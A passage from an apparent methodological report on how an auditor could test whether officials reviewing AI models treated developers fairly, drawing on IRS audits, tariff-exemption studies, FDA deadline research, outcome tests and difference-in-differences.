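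The same letter said that the IRS had sent the team 30 percent of groups with "progress" or "progressive" in their names and 100 percent of those with Tea Party names. Three weeks later, TIGTA (2013) corrected the first figure to 7 of 21 groups and said the second was true only of its samples. A search of all 4,510 applications from which it had drawn those samples found 12 groups with Tea Party names that the IRS had not treated as political cases by May 2012. TIGTA did not give a new percentage. Even accurate percentages would not settle the question, because a group with "progress" in its name may have no interest in elections. A fair comparison would need groups that campaigned about equally.

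In a later and much broader audit, *Review of Selected Criteria Used to Identify Tax-Exempt Applications for Review* (2017), TIGTA identified 259 criteria that the IRS might have used between 2004 and 2013, mostly to look for problems such as fraud or links to terrorism. It examined 17, most of which congressional staff from both parties had suggested. The 17 included "Progressive", "Occupy" and successors to ACORN, a left-leaning community organization, as well as "Pink Slip Program", which officials had used to find Tea Party groups.

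Some left-leaning groups also waited a long time. Officials selected five cases under the "Occupy" criterion, and the four they closed in fiscal 2014 took an average of 791 days, compared with 454 days for all applications that needed more information. One "Progressive" group waited 1,213 days at a time when the average was 103. But TIGTA could confirm only four cases selected as "Progressive", all from 2005 and 2006. The officials who coordinated Tea Party cases in 2010 refused "progressive" applications and sent them back, generally to the ordinary queue.

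The second audit therefore shows that officials used names to select groups of different political leanings, but not that they treated the two sides equally. TIGTA's *Agency Statement On Audit Report* (2017) notes that the 17 criteria affected significantly fewer groups than those in the first audit, and that the two sets are hard to compare. In July 2012, the IRS had looked at the names of 199 social welfare groups among the political cases and judged about three-quarters of them to be conservative and fewer than ten to be liberal. This count is suggestive, but it doesn't show the political makeup of all the applicants that planned to campaign. If three-quarters of those applicants were conservative, neutral officials would have selected about the same share.

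By 2017 the missing information was hard to recover. The IRS had a list of selected cases for only one of the 17 criteria, so TIGTA searched for names and requested 927 files. It found 146 relevant political cases and could confirm that officials had used the criteria to select 83 of them. Only three of the 21 former employees it contacted agreed to an interview. An auditor of AI release review would do better to ask early for every criterion officials use to select models for review, and for a list of the models they screened out. Asking only about the developer that complained would repeat the main weakness of the first IRS audit.

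### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

Officials may also have had a good reason that is missing from the records the auditor can see, such as a classified test result. Sensitivity analysis calculates how strong such a hidden difference would have to be to explain the whole gap. The idea came out of the debate over whether smoking causes lung cancer. *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) recounts the argument that if smokers have nine times the risk of nonsmokers, and smoking is not the cause, then the real cause must be at least nine times as common among smokers.

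A popular measure is the E-value. Suppose officials approve 80 percent of firm B's applications and 40 percent of firm A's. The risk ratio, RR, is 80/40, or 2, and the formula gives

E-value = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)) = 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41

A hidden trait 3.41 times as common among B's applications as among A's could explain the whole gap only if it also made approval at least 3.41 times as likely. For example, suppose all of B's models had passed a secret security test but only 29 percent of A's had. If officials approved 80 percent of the models that passed and 23 percent of those that failed, regardless of who filed them, they would approve 80 percent of B's models and 40 percent of A's without any favoritism.

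As *Inverse Confounding Analysis* (2026) notes, the formula describes the special case in which the two links are equally strong. More generally, if the trait is *a* times as common among B's applications and makes approval *b* times as likely, it can produce a ratio no larger than

ab / (a + b − 1)

A trait five times as common among B's applications would need to make approval only about 2.7 times as likely to explain a ratio of 2. An auditor who rules out a hidden trait of strength 3.41 on one link has therefore not ruled out every innocent explanation. However, *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Any Contrast Under Unmeasured Confounding* (2024) points out that the data sometimes make the limit impossible to reach, so the hidden trait would have to be even stronger.

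The E-value depends on whether the auditor compares approvals or refusals. The same officials refused 60 percent of A's applications and 20 percent of B's, a ratio of 3, which has an E-value of 5.45. Reporting only the refusals makes the finding look more robust, so it is better to report both. The formula also doesn't work directly for most comparisons of approval speed. *A sensitivity analysis for non-inferiority studies with non-randomised data* (2025) explains that it can be applied to a hazard ratio when the outcome is fairly rare, for example when it occurs in less than 15 percent of cases, but most agencies approve a far larger share of applications.

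An E-value does not account for chance. If each firm had filed only ten applications, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 17 percent of the time. With 100 applications each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but the true ratio could still plausibly be as low as 1.54, which has an E-value of about 2.5.

Rosenbaum bounds show how likely luck and a hidden difference together would be to produce the pattern seen in matched pairs. Suppose the auditor matches ten of A's cases with ten of B's, and A's case took longer in nine of the pairs. If each case in a pair were equally likely to be slower, A would be slower in nine or more pairs only about 1 percent of the time. If a hidden difference made the odds 1.5 to 1 that A's case was slower, that probability could be as high as 5 percent, and at 2 to 1 it could be about 10 percent. A fairly modest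 hidden difference would therefore be enough to undermine this result.

The auditor can judge how strong a hidden difference could plausibly be by leaving out a recorded difference and measuring how much the gap changes. In their artificial police data, Jung and colleagues removed 20 variables describing why officers had made each stop, and their estimates barely changed. They then found that the disparities in the real data would persist even if an unrecorded factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon.

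AI release review is a harder case because a single test can decide the outcome. If officials hold back every model that crosses a classified threshold, the test result could have a much stronger effect than a risk ratio of 3.41. An auditor who has not seen the results should not treat an E-value of 3.41 as strong evidence of favoritism.

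## Testing approvals and denials for political reward and punishment

An auditor who suspects that officials reward supporters and punish opponents can test whether firms' political ties predict which applications they approve. The most detailed such tests concern exemptions from the first Trump administration's tariffs on Chinese goods. Officials refused most of the applications, and researchers can match the published decisions with applicants' campaign contributions.

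### Modeling a yes-or-no decision

A straight-line regression can estimate the probability of approval, but for unusual cases it may predict a probability below zero or above 100 percent. A probit model avoids this:

P(approved) = Φ(β₀ + β₁R + β₂D + β₃L + …)

R and D are the firm's contributions to Republicans and Democrats, L is its lobbying spending, and the dots stand for other facts about the firm and its application. The total in parentheses can be any number, and Φ uses a bell curve to convert it into a probability. A logit model makes the same conversion with a slightly different curve, and its coefficients describe changes in the odds of approval.

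The effect of a coefficient depends on how likely approval already was. Adding 0.5 to the total raises a 50 percent chance to 69 percent, but a 5 percent chance only to about 13 percent. Researchers therefore usually report the average change in percentage points.

The auditor should measure firms' political ties from before the program existed. Firms that are denied approval may start giving to the president's party, just as drug companies may have lobbied because their reviews were slow, and this would make donations seem to hurt a firm's chances. Firms with strong cases may also lobby harder because they expect to win, which makes lobbying look more effective than it is. Donations made before the program existed can't be a response to its decisions, but they may still reflect other differences between firms, such as their industry, that affect approval.

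### The exemptions from tariffs on Chinese goods

Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*. The tariffs came in four rounds from July 2018, and the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) alone decided who got an exemption. The researchers measured each firm's political ties during the 2016 election cycle by its lobbying spending and the contributions from its political action committee (PAC), a fund through which employees and others connected with the firm give to candidates. To check that the tariffs had come as a surprise, they examined stock prices and found that affected firms' shares fell after several of the announcements, though not all.

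Companies filed about 52,700 applications. The researchers kept the 7,015 that came from publicly traded firms and had complete data. USTR approved 14.6 percent of these. The researchers divided contributions and lobbying by the firm's assets so that a large firm would not seem more politically active just because it was large. Their model also controlled for the firm's size, profits, investment and industry, as well as the product type and tariff round.

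| Difference between applications | Change in probability of approval |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation more in contributions to Republicans | +3.94 points |
| One standard deviation more in contributions to Democrats | −3.40 points |
| One standard deviation more in lobbying | +2.15 points |
| Substitute available outside China | −3.3 points |
| Finished product instead of a part or material | −1.71 points |

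For a firm with $7.3 billion in assets, about typical for the sample, a standard deviation (a measure of how widely firms differ) is roughly $44,000 in contributions to Republicans or $13,000 to Democrats. Those are small sums for such companies, so if officials did respond to contributions, they may have cared less about the money than about which party the firm supported. Per dollar, the penalty for giving to Democrats was about three times the reward for giving to Republicans. Firms that gave to both parties still benefited overall, on average, because corporate PACs gave Republicans much more.

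Fotak and colleagues estimate that USTR would have approved 930 applications, about 94 fewer than it did, if political spending had made no difference. The difference is a net figure, so it understates how many decisions politics may have changed.

USTR's stated criteria also mattered. These were harm to American interests, the availability of substitutes, and whether the product was important to "Made in China 2025", a Chinese industrial plan. The estimate for the Chinese plan is hard to believe. In the model, being on a list of the plan's products lowered the chance of approval by 67 percentage points, and the researchers explain that USTR virtually never approved such products. Yet their summary data show that listed products made up 62 percent of approved applications and only 35 percent of rejected ones, which would mean USTR approved about 23 percent of applications for listed products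 and 9 percent of the rest. This problem may not affect the estimates for contributions, which change little when the model leaves out the stated criteria. But it casts doubt on the researchers' conclusion that strategic importance to China was the most important factor.

### How well the result holds up

China had aimed its own tariffs at Republican areas, so officials might have favored firms there for economic reasons. Fotak and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without firms from solidly Republican states. In other versions, they controlled for each firm's state, exposure to political risk and number of employees, or dropped the industries that gave most to Republicans. The results for contributions held in every version. The lobbying result was no longer statistically significant once the model controlled for differences between states.

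The evidence of punishment is more fragile than the evidence of reward. About three-quarters of the applications from firms that made contributions came from firms that gave to both parties, which makes the two effects hard to separate. In an analysis in the online appendix to *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (2024) that includes Democratic contributions but not Republican ones, the penalty for Democratic contributions is less than half as large and not statistically significant. The evidence of punishment therefore depends on comparing firms that gave similar amounts to Republicans but different amounts to Democrats. This comparison is reasonable because a firm's gifts to Republicans could hide the penalty for its gifts to Democrats, but it leaves fewer informative cases than the sample size suggests.

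The 7,015 applications also came from only about 360 firms, since the average firm filed 19, and roughly a third of the firms had a PAC. The researchers adjusted their margins of error for repeat applicants, but the small number of firms still limits the evidence.

A closer comparison used 1,836 applications in which different firms had applied under the same product code and received different decisions. Contributions to Democrats were again associated with denial, and contributions to Republicans with approval, though the Republican association was significant only at the 10 percent level.

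Even these decisions may be consistent. One code can cover several products, and USTR may have judged each by its detailed description. An exemption also applied to every company that imported the product. If officials approved a Republican donor's request, a competitor that had backed Democrats could import the same product free of the tariff, even if officials had refused its own request. Refusing a company's request therefore punished it only if no other company won an exemption for the same product.

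Fotak and colleagues also used stock prices to test whether investors expected politics to matter. After adjusting for market movements, a firm's shares rose by about 0.5 percent over the five days around an approval, or about $51 million for the median firm, and barely moved around a denial. Among approved firms that had made contributions, those leaning less toward Republicans gained about 2.2 percent, while those leaning more toward them lost 0.8 percent. The researchers suggest that approval did not surprise investors in the more Republican-leaning firms because they already expected it.

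This explanation is plausible, but the two groups contained only 85 and 169 approvals, and a similar test on denials was inconclusive. If investors expected Republican donors to win, they may have had other reasons, such as the strength of those firms' cases.

### Favors or better information

A political tie can help a firm by giving officials better information, as when a lobbyist explains that a tariff would force a factory to close. It can also be part of a quid pro quo, in which officials return a favor. A link between lobbying and approval is consistent with either explanation, but Fotak and colleagues argue that contributions can be used to distinguish them. If ties only conveyed information, backing Democrats might not help a firm dealing with a Republican administration, but it should not hurt the firm. They therefore interpret the penalty for backing Democrats as a sign that officials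 were rewarding supporters and punishing opponents.

Other results give this interpretation mixed support. Firms did better if they had hired lobbyists who served in the Trump administration before or afterward. But firms that gave money to Trump's inauguration had no advantage, which is surprising if officials were repaying favors to the president. Firms whose executives personally gave to Republicans were more likely to win approval, while executives' gifts to Democrats made no measurable difference.

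Officials might also have been more willing to believe firms that seemed to share their goals. A factory owner who had backed Republicans and another who had backed Democrats could then make the same claim about lost jobs and get different answers, even if nobody was trading favors. This would still be selective treatment, because USTR's criteria did not include a firm's politics.

Ownership of Chinese subsidiaries could explain the apparent penalty for contributing to Democrats. Eldes, Lee and Osgood (2025), in *Trade lobbying works (for big firms)*, studied all 52,746 requests, including those from private companies, and found that USTR was much less likely to approve requests from firms that owned subsidiaries in China. Fotak and colleagues did not control for this. If the firms that gave more to Democrats were also more likely to own Chinese subsidiaries, the Fotak model would show a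 penalty even if officials never looked at contributions.

Eldes and colleagues also explain the effect of lobbying differently. They used lobbying reports to identify firms that had lobbied on these particular tariffs, and estimated that lobbying raised the chance of approval by 10 to 16 percentage points. The increase was about 4 points for small firms and at least 40 for large ones. In their view, officials learned from lobbying how badly a tariff would hurt a firm, and saved their limited number of exemptions for the firms that mattered most to the American economy. They doubt that deals were the main reason, partly because only about 13 percent of the lobbying went to USTR or the offices of the president and vice president, while more than half went to Congress.

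Eldes and colleagues found no sign that lobbying worked better for firms that gave heavily to Republicans. This does not directly contradict the earlier study, because contributions could help a firm without making its lobbying more effective. Their measure of lobbying has a timing problem because it covers 2018 to 2020, when USTR was already taking applications. The firms with the strongest cases may have been the ones that chose to lobby.

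A change of party in the White House would better test whether officials were rewarding supporters. If they were, contributions to Democrats should help applicants under a Democratic president, and contributions to Republicans should hurt them. In a summary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Fotak and colleagues said they were still obtaining data on the relatively few exemptions the Biden administration had processed.

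### Where firms are and which ones apply

Officials could also favor places that voted for the president. Lopatin, Mendoza and Westenberg (2024), in *Section 301 and politics*, found that approval was 10 percent more likely in counties where the Republican vote share was 10 percentage points higher. But Eldes and colleagues found that firms in states Trump had won comfortably did somewhat worse. The studies measured location differently, so both results could be right, but together they are weak evidence that officials favored Republican areas.

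Lopatin and colleagues also considered which firms chose to apply, because this choice can hide bias. Suppose 100 firms support the president and 100 oppose him, and each could submit one application. In each group, 20 of these applications would be strong and 80 would be weak. Officials approve 60 percent of strong applications from supporters and 40 percent of those from opponents. They approve 20 percent of weak applications from supporters and none from opponents. All the supporters apply, and officials approve 28 percent of their applications. The opponents expect hostility, so only the 20 with strong cases apply. Officials approve 40 percent of these applications, so the opponents have the higher approval rate even though officials treat them worse.

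Eldes and colleagues tried to correct for this by estimating how likely each firm was to apply. An auditor of AI decisions would need a list of developers that could have applied but did not, which is easier to compile for major model launches than for chip exports.

### Does oversight explain the steel result?

Fotak and colleagues ran the same kind of test on exemptions from the 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminum. The Commerce Department decided the exemption requests, and its inspector general oversaw the process. Commerce approved 89 percent of the 14,671 requests, and neither contributions nor lobbying had a statistically significant link with approval. Approval depended on whether other companies objected and whether an American producer could supply the metal. The researchers had expected this result because the program was more transparent and had more oversight.

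The steel data are too imprecise to support that conclusion, because a political effect as strong as the one in the China program could easily have gone undetected. The estimated effect of a dollar given to Republicans, relative to the firm's assets, was about the same as in the China program, and the estimated penalty for a dollar given to Democrats was larger. Neither estimate was statistically significant because the margins of error were very wide. The steel applicants had also given much less, an average of 14 cents to Republicans per million dollars of assets, compared with $2 in the China program.

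The sample may also be unrepresentative. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 232 Investigations* reports that by February 2021 Commerce had granted 170,084 of 288,021 requests (59 percent), though some of the rest may still have been pending. Fotak and colleagues also left out requests that Commerce had rejected as incomplete or containing errors, about 19,000 of 106,000 in GAO's count. An official who wanted to hurt a firm could have rejected its request at that stage.

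The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Certain Communications by Department Officials Suggest Improper Influence* (2019) describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also licenses chip exports, changed a criterion for screening exemption requests within days of hearing from a company that objected to exemptions. The inspector general expected the change to increase rejections and found no evidence that applicants had been able to comment on it.

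Officials had also reconsidered several approvals at an objector's request, although the rules did not allow appeals. The inspector general found no evidence that officials reversed any of these approvals. Auditors examined more than 100 meetings and phone calls between officials and interested parties, and none had an official record of the subjects discussed. The final audit was titled *Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021).

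These findings show an appearance of improper influence, but not that anyone won or lost an exemption because of it. Still, they make it hard to argue that oversight had kept improper influence out of the program. They also suggest that the regression covered the wrong companies. Representative Jackie Walorski, a Republican, complained of "a thumb on the scale favoring objectors", according to MLex's *Metal tariff exclusion report 'extremely troubling,' House Republican says* (2019). The objectors were mostly domestic metal producers, and a study of the applicants' contributions would not detect favors to them. An auditor of AI decisions should therefore record the political ties of competitors who might gain from a refusal.

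### Political ties of AI developers

For AI developers, an auditor would need to look well beyond PAC contributions.

| Tie | Where to look | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Company PAC contributions | Federal election records | The limit of $5,000 per candidate per election leaves little difference between large firms |
| Gifts from founders and executives | Federal election records | Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums, may receive money from groups that hide their donors |
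| Lobbying | Lobbying disclosure reports | Some reports barely describe the subject |
| Former officials on the staff or board | Company filings and biographies | They also bring expertise that improves applications |
| Investments by officials or their families | Ethics disclosures and ownership records | Funds and private companies can hide the owner |
| Public disputes with officials | Court records and dated statements | The dispute may concern a real safety problem |

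The auditor should record these ties as they stood before the program began. For release review, that means before the president's order of June 2, 2026, and preferably before the May draft. Even the earlier date is less reliable than the one in the tariff study, because developers could see that some form of regulation might be coming and had time to build ties in preparation. If a dispute began after the order, the auditor should also record when it began, to separate decisions made before the dispute from those made after it.

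The auditor also needs an outcome that varies. If officials almost never refuse an AI model outright, a probit regression of approvals will reveal very little. The auditor may learn more by analyzing which AI models officials sent for extra scrutiny or limited to selected customers.

The small number of developers is a much harder problem. Suppose five developers each submit 20 models. The auditor has 100 decisions but only five firms to compare, and each firm's past donations are the same for all 20 of its models. With five firms, the auditor can estimate the separate effects of at most four fixed traits, however many models the firms submit, and the table above lists six.

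Political ties can also be correlated, which can make their effects as hard to separate as those of a developer's size and track record. The developer that sued the government might also have given the least to the president's party and employed none of his former officials. If the auditor combined the ties into a single score, the estimate would depend on how much weight a lawsuit got compared with a donation. It makes more sense to compare a developer's cases before and after one of its ties changes, as some studies of merger review have done, and to use statistical tests designed for a handful of firms.

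## Using later results to test whether the bar was lower

An outcome test examines how approved cases turned out, whereas studies of approvals and denials examine which applicants succeeded. If officials held a favored firm to a lower standard, its approved products should later cause harm more often than other firms' products.

The economist Gary Becker proposed this test for bank lending, and Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain it in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. Even if minority applicants are less creditworthy on average, those who get loans should repay as often as white borrowers when lenders apply the same standard to everyone. If they repay more often, lenders may have been accepting only exceptionally qualified minority applicants. For a regulator, the equivalent of default is harm from an approved product. If 6 percent of firm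 A's approved products turn out to be unsafe and only 2 percent of firm B's do, officials may have been easier on A.

The test is attractive because the auditor doesn't need to see everything the officials saw. A classified test result can invalidate a comparison of approval rates, but it matters less in this test because officials should have used whatever they knew to hold both firms to the same limit.

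### When the firms' products differ in risk

Suppose officials approve any product with less than a 5 percent risk of serious harm, whoever makes it. Half of firm A's products carry a 1 percent risk and half carry 4 percent, while all of firm B's carry 4 percent. Officials approve them all, so the average risk of approved products is 2.5 percent for A and 4 percent for B. B looks favored, although both firms faced the same bar.

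The test can also give the wrong answer when favoritism is real. In the second row of this table, officials accept risks of up to 10 percent from A but still only 5 percent from B.

| Limit for A | Limit for B | A's products | B's products | Average risk of A's approved products | Average risk of B's approved products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Half at 1%, half at 4% | All at 4% | 2.5% | 4% |
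| 10% | 5% | Three-quarters at 1%, a quarter at 9% | All at 4% | 3% | 4% |

A quarter of A's products would have failed under B's limit, yet B still looks like the favored firm.

Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. The bar affects only products near it, but the average also includes products that would have passed easily. Adding approval rates to the comparison doesn't always help. Simoiu and colleagues give an example in which police search 71 percent of red drivers and 64 percent of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39 percent and 44 percent of those searches. Both comparisons suggest bias against red drivers. The same four numbers could arise if police searched red drivers when they thought the chance of contraband was at least 30 percent, and blue drivers when they thought it was at least 35 percent. But they could also arise if the threshold for blue drivers was only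 25 percent, in which case the bias would be against blue drivers.

Knowles, Persico and Todd argued in 2001 that the average can still reveal the bar if people respond to how often police search them. In their model, drivers weigh the benefit of carrying contraband against the risk of a search, and in equilibrium the success rate of searches equals the officers' bar for searching. Critics objected that this requires every driver to know how likely a search is. For the model to apply to AI, developers would have to submit riskier and riskier models until each model was right at the bar, which is hard to imagine when most developers have never seen the release framework.

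Anwar and Fang instead compared officers of different races. They argued that if no officers are prejudiced, the ranking of racial groups by search rate or success rate should be the same whatever the officers' own race. An auditor could compare two review teams in a similar way, but the method would miss a bias that all the officials share, such as favoritism ordered by senior officials.

### Estimating the bar itself

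Simoiu and colleagues' own solution, the threshold test, estimates the bar and the spread of risk together. They designed it for police searches. Adapted to approvals, it treats each product as going through three steps:

1. The product has a risk of harm, *p*, drawn from a distribution for that firm and office. The distribution has an average, φ, and a second number, λ, which is larger when the firm's products are more alike.
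2. Officials approve the product if *p* is below their limit for that firm, *t*.
3. If they approve it, it later causes harm with probability *p*.

The auditor then looks for the values of φ, λ and *t* that best fit the share of products approved and the share of approved products that caused harm. If *t* is clearly higher for A than for B, officials accepted more risk from A.

With a single office, this can't work without further assumptions. Each firm supplies two facts, its approval rate and its harm rate, but has three unknowns. The threshold test gets around this by using many offices and assuming that risk has a firm part and an office part:

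φ = logit⁻¹(φ_firm + φ_office)

λ = exp(λ_firm + λ_office)

Here logit⁻¹ converts the logit model's output to a probability. A firm with riskier products than its competitors must then have riskier products in every office. Three firms and four offices give 24 facts and 24 unknowns (12 limits and 12 numbers describing risk), so the facts are just sufficient in principle. Simoiu and colleagues had far more data, 4.5 million traffic stops by North Carolina's 100 largest police departments, and found that infra-marginality can make the outcome test misleading in practice. If one office reviews every AI model, the answer would depend mostly on the auditor's starting assumptions.

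The test also assumes that officials judge risk correctly. If they honestly overestimate the safety of a familiar firm's products, more of those products will cause harm, and the test will show a lower bar even though officials meant to apply the same one. A neutral agency may also accept somewhat more risk from a firm it knows well, as in Carpenter's model of drug approval, so an experienced firm could face a genuinely lower bar without favoritism. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) also objects that the threshold test takes considerable statistical knowledge to carry out properly.

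The risk scores officials assigned before approval would be more useful than any of these methods. If officials cleared A's model with a risk score of 9 and refused B's with a score of 6, the auditor could question the decision without waiting for either model to cause harm.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Researchers have also used drugs' safety records after approval to examine whether the FDA reviews drugs less carefully when time is short. These studies compare drugs by when the agency approved them rather than by who made them, but they show what an auditor can learn from such records.

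The 1992 law that let the FDA charge companies fees came with deadlines of six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others, with the 12 months later cut to 10. The FDA was supposed to meet these deadlines for 90 percent of drugs, and tens of millions of dollars in fees were at stake. Once a drug had missed its deadline, approving it quickly no longer helped the agency reach its target.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For priority drugs under the new deadline, the approval hazard was eight times as high in month six as in month four, and by month eight it had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the law, the hazard had been lower in month six than in either of those months. For other drugs, approvals surged in month 12, and the surge moved to month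 10 when the deadline moved there. That shift makes it hard to attribute the bunching to the drugs themselves.

The researchers then compared the safety records of 337 drugs approved under the deadlines. They allowed for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the number of earlier drugs for the same disease and the company's previous approvals. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later getting a new black-box warning, a prominent safety warning on the label. Their odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high, but withdrawals are so rare that the true ratio could plausibly be from about 1.5 to 32.

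A worse safety record doesn't necessarily mean the FDA approved drugs it would otherwise have refused. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that officials rushed the final stages of review, when they settle the wording of the label and consult outside advisers. A drug that deserved approval could then reach the market with inadequate warnings. They found some evidence that drugs approved near a deadline were less likely to go before an advisory committee, but the link was statistically significant in only one of two models.

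Their analysis also includes something close to an outcome test of experienced firms. Each previous approval a company had was associated with about 3 percent higher odds of a new black-box warning, a result significant only at the 10 percent level. Previous approvals had no clear link with withdrawals. Even if the pattern is real, experienced companies may sell drugs that more people take, which gives doctors more chances to notice a problem.

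### The FDA's objections

The dispute began with an earlier version of this research, which Carpenter and two colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. The FDA replied that its records of approval times differed from theirs. Janet Woodcock, its head of drug evaluation, denied that deadlines affected safety and said the "FDA won't approve a drug if we're not ready", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

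Carpenter corrected the figures that July. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives both sets:

| Version | Drugs approved near a deadline with severe safety problems | Other drugs with severe safety problems |
|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% |
| July 2008 | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 |

The gap narrowed from nearly five times to three times. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. He put his raw data online so that others could check.

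A few errors can change the result when the counts are this small. The corrected percentages represent about 13 drugs approved near a deadline and 11 approved at other times. If four of those 13 had actually been approved at other times, the rates would be about 11 and 7 percent, and the gap would no longer be statistically significant.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected that the 2012 paper omitted obvious confounders and that its data still contained clear errors. After cleaning the data and adding controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety. As an FDA economist, Nardinelli had a stake in the answer, but Carpenter also had findings to defend.

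Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings* that priority drugs and drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval were more likely to have serious safety problems later. Approval close to the FDA's deadline did not predict these problems. RAPS reported that the study covered just over 200 drugs, of which 11 were withdrawn and 30 got new boxed warnings. With so few cases, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

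Other evidence suggests haste does matter. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that regulators in several countries approve far more drugs in December than in other months, although no official year-end deadline requires this. In the United States and the European Union, drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than other drugs for the same diseases approved in the same year. Companies did not seem to be saving their riskiest drugs for December, since American drugs officially due for a decision that month had no more reports than others.

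The bunching before deadlines is therefore well supported, but its effect on safety remains uncertain. An auditor comparing firms should still match cases by how close their approval came to a deadline or the end of the year. Otherwise a firm could appear to have faced a lower bar because more of its applications happened to be decided at busy times.

### What could count as a later result for AI

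For AI models and chip exports, the auditor would have to decide what counts as a bad result before looking at which firms had one.

| Later result | Possible measure | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful incidents | Serious incidents per million users in the first six months | Investigators may not know which model an attacker used |
| Broken safeguards | Hours a fixed team of testers needs to get around them | Developers may change the safeguards after release |
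| Diverted chips | Share of licensed chips missing from the approved site | Inspectors may visit some buyers more often |

Serious incidents are the outcome closest to what a release review is meant to prevent, but they may be too rare to compare. Suppose each of A's approved models has a 4 percent chance of causing one, and each of B's has a 2 percent chance. If each firm releases 20 models, there is about a 30 percent chance that neither firm will have an incident. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the auditor would need roughly 1,100 models from each firm.

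Waiting longer would help, but AI models may not stay on sale long enough. In a study of new drugs reported by Healio (2017), the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years.

Broken safeguards are probably a better measure, because testers can look for them instead of waiting for a disaster. But people don't test every model equally hard. If two models each have ten serious flaws, and testers find 80 percent of the flaws in one and 20 percent in the other, the public record will show eight flaws in the first and two in the second. The way around Fable 5's safeguards would count against Anthropic. If nobody tried the same technique on GPT-5.5, it wouldn't count against OpenAI, even if it worked there too. The comparison would be fairer if the same testers spent the same number of hours on every model, using the version the developer first released.

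Official actions after release are an even less reliable measure. In their earlier paper on deadlines, Carpenter and colleagues noted that a regulator may be reluctant to revisit its own approvals, so they also counted withdrawals in other industrialized countries. Officials who favor a developer might clear its model too easily and then ignore the problems that follow, which would leave the developer with an excellent record, while officials who want to punish a developer might investigate every minor complaint. Findings from independent laboratories or foreign governments would be more reliable evidence.

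The conditions officials attach to an approval can also distort the results. A model limited to a few selected customers has fewer chances to cause an incident than one open to everyone, and a company with licenses for only a few chips may have nothing worth diverting. The auditor therefore needs to divide incidents by the amount of use and compare models released on similar terms.

None of these measures covers a product that officials refused. As Cohen and colleagues point out, nobody observes the harm that a rejected drug would have done. Delay is almost as hard to study this way. If officials make B wait six extra months for every model but then apply the usual standard, B's approved models may have the same safety record as A's, and an outcome test will not detect the unequal treatment. B's record might even be better, because B had six more months to fix flaws.

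A refused product sometimes reaches users anyway, because the developer releases it in another country or officials reverse their decision, as the Commerce Department did when it lifted its controls on Anthropic's models. If Fable 5 then caused no serious harm, that would be some evidence that the controls had been unnecessary, but only if its safeguards were the same as before.

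## Using political changes to identify cause: evidence from merger review

A sudden slowdown after a quarrel with the government is better evidence of retaliation than a lasting gap between firms, because a developer's size and its record with the agency rarely change suddenly. But something else may have changed at the same time, such as the number of reviewers. Difference-in-differences addresses this problem by comparing the change in one group after an event with the change in a group the event did not affect.

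### Subtracting the ordinary change

In this invented example, firm A quarrels with the government and several similar firms do not.

| | Average review before the quarrel | Average review after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | 40 days | 70 days | +30 |
| Other firms | 35 days | 50 days | +15 |

The estimated effect of the quarrel is

(A after − A before) − (others after − others before) = (70 − 40) − (50 − 35) = 15 days

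Looking only at firm A would give an estimate of 30 days, which includes a slowdown that affected everyone. Comparing the firms only after the quarrel would give 20 days, which includes the five extra days that A was already waiting before the quarrel.

A regression gives the same answer and lets the auditor adjust for differences between cases:

review days = β₀ + β₁(firm A) + β₂(after) + β₃(firm A × after) + …

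With the numbers above and no adjustments, β₀ is 35, β₁ is 5, β₂ is 15 and β₃, the estimate of interest, is 15.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that A's reviews would have lengthened by the same 15 days as everyone else's without the quarrel. Nobody can observe that directly. The assumption also depends on the unit of measurement. If A's reviews go from 40 days to 80 while other firms' go from 20 to 40, the estimated effect is 20 days, but it is zero in percentage terms because both groups' reviews doubled. The auditor should choose between days and percentages beforehand, based on how delays arise. A new mandatory test would probably add the same number of days to every review, while a staff shortage might lengthen them all in proportion.

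The comparison firms must also be unaffected by the event, which is doubtful when they share reviewers with A. Suppose officials set A's applications aside and use the time to finish other firms' reviews. If A's reviews become 10 days longer and the others' become 10 days shorter, the estimate is 20 days, twice A's actual delay.

### Representatives on the judiciary committees

Mergers suit this method because companies must report every merger above a certain size, so officials can't choose which ones to review. The House and Senate Judiciary Committees oversee both merger agencies, and their members can hold hearings or recommend smaller budgets. In *Political Influence and Merger Antitrust Reviews*, Mehta, Srinivasan and Zhao (2017) studied 1,013 mergers between publicly traded American companies from 1998 to 2010 to see whether companies from those members' districts and states got better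 treatment.

For each company, they added up the years that its senators and House members had served on the two committees. Foot Locker, for example, had a senator with nine years and a House member with eight, for a total of 17. They then examined how each review ended. The agencies ended the waiting period early for 479 mergers, cleared 480 later without conditions, cleared 48 with conditions, and went to court to block six.

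The table shows the effects of one standard deviation more seniority, or about 11 years of committee service, for mergers likely to reduce competition.

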